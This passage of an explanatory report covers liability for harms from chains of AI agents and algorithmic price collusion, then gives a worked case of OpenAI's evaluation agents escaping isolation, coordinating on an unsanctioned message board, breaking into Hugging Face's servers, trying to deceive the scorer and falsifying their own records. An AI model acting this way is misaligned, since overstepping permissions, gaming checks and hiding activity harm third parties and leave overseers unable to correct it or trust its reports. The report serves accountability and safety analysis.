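To recover damages from several wrongdoers, the vaccine maker normally has to show that each one's fault contributed to the loss. Srinivasan thinks this is nearly impossible without a record of what passed between the agents at each hand-off. If only the distributor's request and a container of frozen vaccines survive, the unit could have gone missing at any hand-off.

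Courts have dealt with missing evidence before. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't tell whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, the same court let him call on all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened.

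The vaccine maker is in much the same position as that patient, since the companies hold any records. But both cases involved a known group of people, and the vaccine maker may never learn that Z was involved. Both hunters had also been careless, whereas a court might find that one of the three companies did nothing wrong. These precedents could help a victim who knows the names of everyone in the chain, but they provide no way to identify an unknown company.

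### When one company can't pay

Suppose the records survive and a court assigns 50% of the fault to X, 30% to Y and 20% to Z, but X is insolvent and uninsured. How much the vaccine maker recovers then depends on a rule unrelated to AI.

Under several-only liability, each company pays only its own share. Y pays $3 million, Z pays $2 million, and the vaccine maker bears the loss of X's $5 million share. Under joint and several liability, the vaccine maker can collect the full $10 million from any liable company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. If they divide X's share in proportion to their own, Y pays another $3 million and Z another $2 million.

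| Rule | Y pays | Z pays | Vaccine maker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several only | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Joint and several | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Several only, nobody can trace Z | $3 million | Nothing | $3 million |
| Joint and several, nobody can trace Z | $10 million | Nothing | $10 million |

The table assumes the court keeps the same shares when Z is missing. Under that assumption, joint liability gives Y a $4 million incentive to record which agent it called. Several-only liability gives it no such incentive, and may even reward a company for keeping poor records that make its own share hard to prove.

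Joint liability is hard on Z, which pays 40% of the loss for 20% of the fault. If the vaccine maker sues Z alone, Z must pay $10 million and then try to recover $6 million from Y. Small companies that supply a single tool might leave the market if every job carried this risk. But someone has to bear X's $5 million share, and the vaccine maker had no say in which agents took part, while Y could at least have refused jobs from companies without insurance.

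American states differ on the rule. Pennsylvania, for example, generally keeps joint liability for defendants with at least 60% of the fault, and none of these three would reach that share. The European product liability directive makes all companies liable under it jointly and severally liable to an injured person, but the vaccine maker couldn't use it because it is a company.

*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort law, argues that in public debate people tend to blame either the person who gave the instruction or the company that built the system, although the law has long had ways to spread liability. The victim also doesn't have to sue everyone involved. In Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), one expert compares the situation to a homeowner who sues the shop that sold a faulty product, leaving the shop to sue the manufacturer.

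Srinivasan wants legislators to choose a rule for chains that no person authorised. They could adopt joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. With the presumption, the vaccine maker would have much less to prove. But the coordinating agent here belongs to X, so the presumption alone would give the vaccine maker a claim against an insolvent company.

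A working group of Singaporean lawyers thought strict liability could spare users and third parties the cost of complicated disputes over each company's share of liability. Its discussions appear in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology. The group also worried that strict liability might have no clear limits and might make people careless because somebody else would pay. Most members thought contract and negligence law could handle many cases with some adaptation, and that the cost of proving those cases was the greater difficulty.

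### Collusion without an agreement

Unlike companies in a chain, competitors whose agents keep prices high don't share a task, and their customers face a more basic obstacle than dividing liability among the companies.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", which generally require some contact between the companies. Neither prohibits a company from watching its rivals' prices and independently deciding not to undercut them, which is what the pricing programs in the experiments described earlier did.

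In an American price-fixing case, customers can recover three times their loss. Each conspirator is liable for the whole amount, and one that pays can't make the others contribute. If two box sellers agreed to overcharge their customers by $10 million, either could end up paying $30 million. The customers would probably recover nothing under section 1 of the Sherman Act if the sellers' agents learned to overcharge by the same amount without an agreement.

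Reid and colleagues distinguish collusion through open messages, through prices alone, and through hidden signals, such as a pattern in the size or timing of bids. Open messages look most like an agreement, although a court would still have to attribute them to the companies. Hidden signals may be just as much an agreement but leave nothing a judge could read.

The recent cases mostly concern competitors that use the same software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025, guests sued because Las Vegas hotels had all licensed one company's pricing program. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because a hotel's licence with its software supplier did not by itself restrain competition among the hotels. The facts were worse for RealPage because its software recommended rents using private data from competing landlords. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would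 bar RealPage from training its models on private data less than 12 months old.

California and New York have also passed laws on pricing algorithms. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes competition claims under state law easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently. New York's law, in force since December 2025, targets software that coordinates rents by pooling landlords' data.

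None of these measures clearly covers collusion that separate agents learn. The box sellers' agents share no software supplier or private data, and need only each other's past prices, which are public. California's rules would make it easier for their customers to get into court, but the customers would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion to win. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement, but courts have limited that power. In 1984 an appeals court overturned the Commission's order against petrol-additive makers that had followed similar pricing practices without colluding.

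The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed prohibiting pricing programs that have certain properties, whether or not anyone agreed to collude. A regulator could test for one such property, retaliation, with the forced price cuts described earlier. But companies also match rivals' price cuts in healthy competition. The regulator would have to show that the program cut its price further or for longer than made sense except as a punishment, and experts would argue about that in every case.

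Until legislators settle this, marketplaces may be able to do more than courts. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace should monitor sellers' prices for suspicious patterns and suspend the agents involved. It can do this under its own terms, without proving a conspiracy. The checks have to be compulsory, because sellers profit from collusion and won't volunteer for them. But a marketplace that earns a percentage of every sale also profits from high prices, so someone else should monitor the marketplace too.

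### Who can act before anything goes wrong

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if the companies had prepared for them. Kolt (2026, *Notre Dame Law Review*) explains that the usual ways of managing an unreliable agent, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to support liability.

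The preparations a company can make depend on whose agents its own will interact with. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia describe three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules that they have agreed among themselves or accepted from a marketplace. In the third, agents interact in an open environment with no common authority.

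The analysis then covers four practices at each tier: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. Authorisation ensures that each agent acts with a mandate from its principal. Oversight lets people understand what the agents are doing and step in. Evaluation checks whether the system is fit for its purpose, both before and after release.

| | One owner | Shared rules | Open environment |
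|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The owner | Each owner, and whoever runs the shared system | Each owner for its own agents; otherwise only voluntary joint efforts |
| Attribution | Log every hand-off | Join the members' signed logs through shared identities | Trace only agents whose owners have adopted an identity standard |
| Authorisation | Narrow permissions at each step | Confirm terms on both sides and allow time to cancel | Cap what one's own agents can spend and how many copies they can start |
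| Oversight | Give staff power to stop any agent | Monitor all members' agents together | Watch one's own agents |
| Evaluation | Test the assembled system | Test members' agents together | Test one's own agent against hostile strangers |

A company's tier depends on where it deploys its agent, not on how advanced the agent is. X put its agent in the third tier by letting it hire from a public directory. It could have moved to the second by using only freight companies that had signed a common set of rules. A company can also change tier without noticing. If a customer starts using an AI browser to talk to a company's service agent, the company no longer governs every agent in the conversation.

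### Recording who asked whom

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every hand-off, stating which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. In the vaccine example, the first entry would show "8 °C" leaving X's agent and the second would show "8" leaving Y's, so an investigator could find the fault in minutes.

The record should also show for whom each agent was acting and what it was allowed to do. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, realises during the negotiations that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes the deal above the new one. Requiring agents to recheck their authority before every commitment would have prevented this. The record would show which limit was in force when the agent signed. An agent that delegates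 part of a job should pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

None of this works unless each agent has an identity that can be traced to a person or company. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Some of the technical pieces exist. Srinivasan mentions published conventions for logging what agents do and an American standards programme on agent identity, announced in February 2026. She thinks the missing piece is a legal duty to use them.

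Signed logs are limited as evidence in court because, according to Reid and colleagues, a signature shows that a company has committed itself to an entry, but not that the event took place.

Records explain a failure only afterwards, so the companies should also test their agents together. Under shared rules, they can make joint tests a condition of membership and run them in a common test environment. One trial shipment with a thermometer in the container would have revealed the confusion over units. X couldn't arrange a joint test, because it didn't know which freight agents its own agent would choose. It could have tested its agent against simulated freight agents, but that would have revealed the confusion only if X had thought to include some that used Fahrenheit.

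### Contracts that leave everything to the customer

Companies can use contracts to settle in advance who will pay. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake.

Suppose the distributor accepted such terms from X and also promised to reimburse X for any claims. This time X is solvent and pays its $5 million share to the vaccine maker. X can then ask the distributor for the money, so the distributor pays half the loss despite having no share of the fault. The distributor might resist, since courts often read clauses narrowly when they protect a company from its own negligence, but it would have to fight that case against a larger opponent.

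The terms don't bind the vaccine maker, which never signed them. But IMDA's working group notes that third parties generally can't enforce protections that the companies in the chain have promised one another. If Z had promised Y to confirm every temperature, the vaccine maker ordinarily couldn't sue Z for breaking that promise.

Providers have a fair argument for these terms. They can't see what their customers do with an agent, and customers can limit what the agent is allowed to access. That supports making customers responsible for the instructions and permissions they give the agent, but not for a learned objective or the agent's choice of partners, which only the provider can correct. The working group expects that if nobody intervenes, parties with little bargaining power will accept most of the risk.

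A customer that can negotiate should ask for a fairer division of losses, a list of the outside agents the provider's agent may call, and notice when that list changes. It also needs the right to see the logs after an incident, for as long as a claim could arise. Reid and colleagues also suggest that companies under shared rules should name an arbitrator in advance, decide what will count as evidence, and set a period for cancelling large commitments.

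### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would cover part of X's unpaid share. If X had been insured for $3 million, the vaccine maker would have recovered $8 million under several-only liability instead of $5 million. Under joint liability it would still have recovered everything, but Y would have paid $4.2 million instead of $6 million, and Z $2.8 million instead of $4 million. The vaccine maker could also insure its own stock. Its insurer would then pay without a dispute over fault and be left to pursue the three companies.

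Companies' existing insurance policies may not cover harm by their AI agents. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Liability policies also usually exclude harm that the insured company caused deliberately. If courts began to treat an agent's persistence as its company's intention, as Gervais and Nay propose, the insurer might not have to pay a victim who won the case.

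Shared flaws make this cover hard to price. In the earlier example of 500 firms using copies of one purchasing agent, suppose each bad order costs $100,000. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays for about ten bad orders, or $1 million, in a typical month. If they come from a shared flaw, it may pay nothing for years and then $50 million in a single month. The insurer would therefore want to know how many of its customers use the same model, which is another reason to keep records of what each agent is built on.

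### The case against compulsory records

Traceability costs money, and much of its benefit goes to whoever would otherwise have paid too much. A log of the vaccine shipment would have moved part of the bill from one company to another, but it wouldn't have kept the vaccines at the right temperature. Society gains only to the extent that companies take more care because they expect to be traced, or use the logs to find and fix faults.

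Suppose a service makes a million hand-offs a day and recording each one costs a tenth of a cent, for a total of $365,000 a year. If better care and quicker repairs cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 4% to 3%, the expected saving is $100,000, and the records aren't worth their cost. If the service recorded only the 5% of hand-offs that cross a company boundary and commit money or goods, it would spend about $18,000 and might keep most of the benefit. These figures are invented, but it is probably best to record fewer hand-offs and record them well.

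Complete records are also dangerous because they would list the distributor's customers, prices and stock levels, and several companies would hold copies. Reid and colleagues point out that agents have to share context to coordinate, and that this sharing is how private information leaks. They also warn against using monitored messages to train agents, which could teach them to communicate in ways that people can't read.

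A duty to keep records would mainly affect companies that already intended to behave well. Someone running an open-source agent at home has no provider to issue the agent an identity, and a fraudster won't apply for one. Even full logs may not settle a dispute, because the best automated methods for reading them usually fail to find the step where things went wrong. Some harms have no such step because they arise from many individually reasonable actions. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation", where an investigator can attribute the outcome only to the whole group.

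Accountability may also make companies too cautious. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites research showing that people who expect to account for their actions become warier of change and take fewer risks. Some wariness would be welcome in a company about to connect its agent to strangers, but less so if it stopped a hospital from adopting a service that prevents shortages.

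These objections count against recording everything, but much less against a narrow duty to record consequential hand-offs between companies. The companies could keep those records sealed unless a dispute arose, and delete them once the time for bringing a claim had passed. A legislature that didn't want to impose even this duty could let courts presume that a company in the chain was at fault if it couldn't show what its agent received and sent on. Each company could then decide whether the records were worth keeping. The presumption wouldn't help a victim who couldn't find out which companies were in the chain, so identifying each agent's owner would still have to be compulsory.

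## A worked case: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, but nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

Three accounts let us apply the earlier questions to this case in order. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. It describes what they found in the agents' messages and written reasoning.

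### What OpenAI specified

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag. Agents were told that they would fail if they got the flag any other way. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access, though it could install software from an internal package store. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most its models could do.

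Parts of this specification conflicted. The instructions ruled out other routes to the flag, but OpenAI's scoring did not check which route an agent had taken. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they all shared a package store that was not designed to stop its users from communicating.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has given OpenAI a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% are impossible. Both figures could be right, because a model that got a flag by cheating would have made an impossible task look solved.

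The specification also includes the training objective. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

### What the agents did

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the package store. Other agents found it and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as an unsanctioned message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used it.

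Within hours, agents on the board could produce correct flags without doing the tasks, and they could have submitted these and passed. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they began looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Some got onto the internet. On 10 July one found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed online, and early the next day it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data.

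About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

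For about a week, Hugging Face could tell that agents had attacked it but not whose they were, so it had nobody to hold responsible. OpenAI noticed a problem only on 19 July, when an alert flagged activity in its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, which connected the two investigations.

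### The reasons the agents gave

Wijk and colleagues used a language model to label the reasons in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
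| See what turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Get the program under test reset | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of them, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records. OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues' reading fits better, because many of the agents had already decided that their tasks had no solution. But the researchers did not check the labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. As with the purchasing agent, the written reasons may not be what produced the behaviour.

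Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI had not known it was hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later evidence is consistent with the absence of malice but not with the ignorance, because agents often wrote that they did not have permission to attack Hugging Face. One noted this and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

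A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept attacking but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could use a compromised account to email a dataset's owner. A fourth vetoed this as social engineering, and the third complied. These agents could recognise a limit and keep to it, so an inability to do so is a poor explanation for the attack.

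Few agents showed such restraint. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, and some of the others may have been busy with something else. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some wrote that it wasn't their task or that they had no one to tell. OpenAI could have removed the second reason by giving the agents a way to report problems.

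### A test that many agents could not pass

Only 22% of the tasks had never been solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If the 93% figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join. Both facts support the view that agents turned to cheating after running out of legitimate things to try.

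However, an impossible task was not enough by itself. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 or more had an unsolved task, but only 1,200 agents in total used the board.

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected strict scoring, so the break-in wasn't the usual case of agents exploiting a weak scorer. If they had known how OpenAI's scoring worked, they could have submitted their flags on 9 July and stopped. The most important mistake in the specification was probably setting impossible tasks without giving the agents an acceptable way to report that they were stuck.

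### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that similar conduct had been rewarded. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface didn't allow this. It took control of the machine to change the time and was also rewarded.

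The rate of such out-of-bounds probing rose over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. In May, agents in training had also begun leaving one another notes in the package store. Unauthorised communication remained about as common throughout the run OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, increased sharply. The agents' use of a message board in July therefore resembled behaviour that training had already reinforced.

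This is good evidence of a learned tendency, but it comes from OpenAI's own review. The rewards also may not have caused the rise during training, because the model was becoming more capable at the same time.

"Winning by any means" may be the wrong description of the tendency. Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for others, and one was urged to do so because the result would "save hundreds". Many of these agents were giving up little, since they already expected the scorer to disqualify them for having seen the flag. But agents would behave this way whether they aimed to pass their own tests or to help the group pass, and we can't tell from the records which aim they had. The records don't show a mesa-optimiser either. The agents compared plans in written reasoning and in messages, and neither report describes a search process inside the network.

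### What the group added

Every agent that read the board could use what the others had discovered. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face, another reproduced it and posted instructions, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents also divided the work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

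Agents assigned as recruiters also pressed other agents to run experiments that might end those agents' runs. One agent hesitated to give up its remaining budget, was told to honour its commitment, and then wrote that it would.

Most of these agents were copies of one model, and copies that read the same news may make the same choice without influencing one another. The 90% may therefore not be a measure of peer pressure. Only 25 of the 100 labelled agents cited an assignment, and 21 cited helping others.

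The break-in also falls outside the strict definition of an interaction effect, because the agents were already breaking their instructions. The evidence best fits a mixed explanation, in which training had made the models inclined to look for forbidden routes, impossible tasks gave many of them a reason to do so at the same time, and the board turned scattered cheating into an organised attack. OpenAI similarly lists impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages between agents as causes.

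### Experiments that could separate the causes

OpenAI could test this explanation with the swap-and-rerun method used on the March order. It would repeat the evaluation with a simulated internet and change one condition at a time.

| Change | Expected result if the factor was necessary | What the two reports contain |
|---|---|---|
| Use only tasks with known solutions | Few agents look for other routes | A comparison of solved and unsolved tasks |
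| Use a version of the model from before the probing increased | Few agents cheat, even on impossible tasks | Rates of probing during training |
| Keep the agents completely apart | Agents cheat, but no large attack follows | Nothing comparable |
| Give a lone agent the board's discoveries without the appeals to join in | It rarely attacks | Nothing comparable |

Testing the first three changes in every combination would take eight sets of runs. These would show, for example, whether the earlier model would also have attacked if it had been given a message board.

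Wijk and colleagues could not run these experiments because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI kept the weights, so it could still run them itself. Until it does, the mixed explanation rests on comparisons between agents that differed in more than one way.

In a related experiment, OpenAI tested models with the instructions and harness it uses for a commercial product, and their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI calls the result preliminary, and it doesn't show where the tendency came from. But it suggests that a simple precaution might have worked, much as the one-line instruction stopped most of the purchasing agent's useless orders.

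### How far the records can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts and ended with about 1,300. They learned only on the last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the narrower dates of 7 to 13 July, when nearly all the material was produced. The behaviour in May was therefore out of scope, as was the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They acknowledge that in some drafting and redaction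 decisions they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but doubt they would have detected any.

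At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests that the agents ran in the hope of misleading the scorer. More skilful falsification might have escaped notice. To check completeness, the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely sender. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

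Hugging Face's records provide a partly independent check. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company took these from logs the agents had left on an outside system, then compared them with logs from its own platform. Both companies' records show the break-in, so it is very well supported. The agents' motives are much less certain, because the only evidence for them is text that the agents wrote and a model then summarised.

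### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI has accepted that its models carried out the attack. Its statement *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. The technical report also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

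There were at least three:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating through the package store. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the store had failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the weakness they had used and resumed testing on 7 July.

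The new message board appeared the next day. OpenAI says the incident leaders had not understood the significance of the earlier communication. It describes the combination of causes as rare and unexpected. That is hard to accept for the escape from isolation, which agents had managed twice in six weeks, but it is a fairer description of the scale of the attack.

### How the views on blame apply

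Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted this particular attack, so by Matthias's argument there would be a responsibility gap. But OpenAI had some control, because it could stop the runs at any time, as it did on 20 July. By Simpson and Müller's standard of reasonable precautions, it should probably have paused the tests until someone had explained why isolated agents were talking to one another.

On Porter's view, OpenAI has to answer for the attack, and whether it deserves blame depends partly on why it took the risk. Measuring dangerous abilities before release is a good reason to take some risk, but the agents did not need to share a package store for that. Hugging Face also bore the risk without agreeing to it.

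It is harder to blame an individual, because the on-call staff saw a message board inside what they took to be a closed environment, while other people knew about the events of May. This is the problem of many hands, but it arose within one company, which could have made sure that the information reached someone able to act on it. OpenAI now plans to define who must respond to such signals and who can halt a test. It therefore seems fairer to blame the company for lacking those arrangements than the person who gave the advice in June.

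Nyholm and Lang would ask what responsibility OpenAI is willing to take on beyond what it is at fault for. Opening its records to outside investigators is part of an answer, and paying for Hugging Face's clean-up would be another part.

### How the legal rules apply

Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and hire outside specialists. The table shows how a claim for those costs might fare.

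| Rule | In Hugging Face's favour | In OpenAI's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The warnings of May, June and July made an escape foreseeable | A court might treat some costs as purely financial loss; the agents used flaws nobody had known about |
| Employer's liability, by analogy | The agents were working on tasks OpenAI had given them | A program can't commit a legal wrong |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The agents had no permission to enter | No person is known to have intended the entry |
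| Product liability | Little | OpenAI never released the research model, and the European directive excludes claims by companies |
| Strict liability, as Ohm proposes | Care would be no defence | OpenAI could still dispute which costs its agents caused |

Negligence looks like Hugging Face's most promising claim. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. American courts generally don't let a claimant use later improvements to prove earlier negligence, but Hugging Face wouldn't need that evidence, because OpenAI could have stopped the run on 27 June or delayed the restart on 7 July without any new technology.

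If California law applied, AB 316 would rule out a defence based on the agents' autonomy, but OpenAI could still argue that others were at fault. Somebody left the credentials exposed, and both the package store's software and Hugging Face's system for processing datasets had unknown flaws. These arguments might reduce what OpenAI owed but would be unlikely to eliminate its liability.

Gervais and Nay's factors would strengthen a claim that depends on intention. The agents kept going for days despite repeated obstacles, and many wrote that they were exceeding their permission. A court that accepted the approach could attribute the agents' intention to OpenAI, even though its staff did not share it.

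Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

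### Why one owner makes the case easier

OpenAI trained the models, gave them their tasks, ran the package store and kept the logs. It would therefore owe the total however an investigator divided the harm among the 700 agents, so nobody has to decide each agent's share. In the vaccine shipment, by contrast, each company's share determined what it paid, and one missing log could change the shares. OpenAI could also shut down every agent of this kind once it understood the problem. If the agents had belonged to 20 companies, each company could have stopped only its own, and the board would have remained until the last one acted.

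Single ownership made the investigation dependent on OpenAI, which held nearly all the evidence about the agents' reasoning and training, chose the dates outsiders could examine and decided what they could publish. OpenAI cooperated, as Wijk and colleagues acknowledge. A less cooperative company could have released only the transcripts that suited it. Investigators could then have learned from Hugging Face's own logs what the agents did on its servers, but very little about why.
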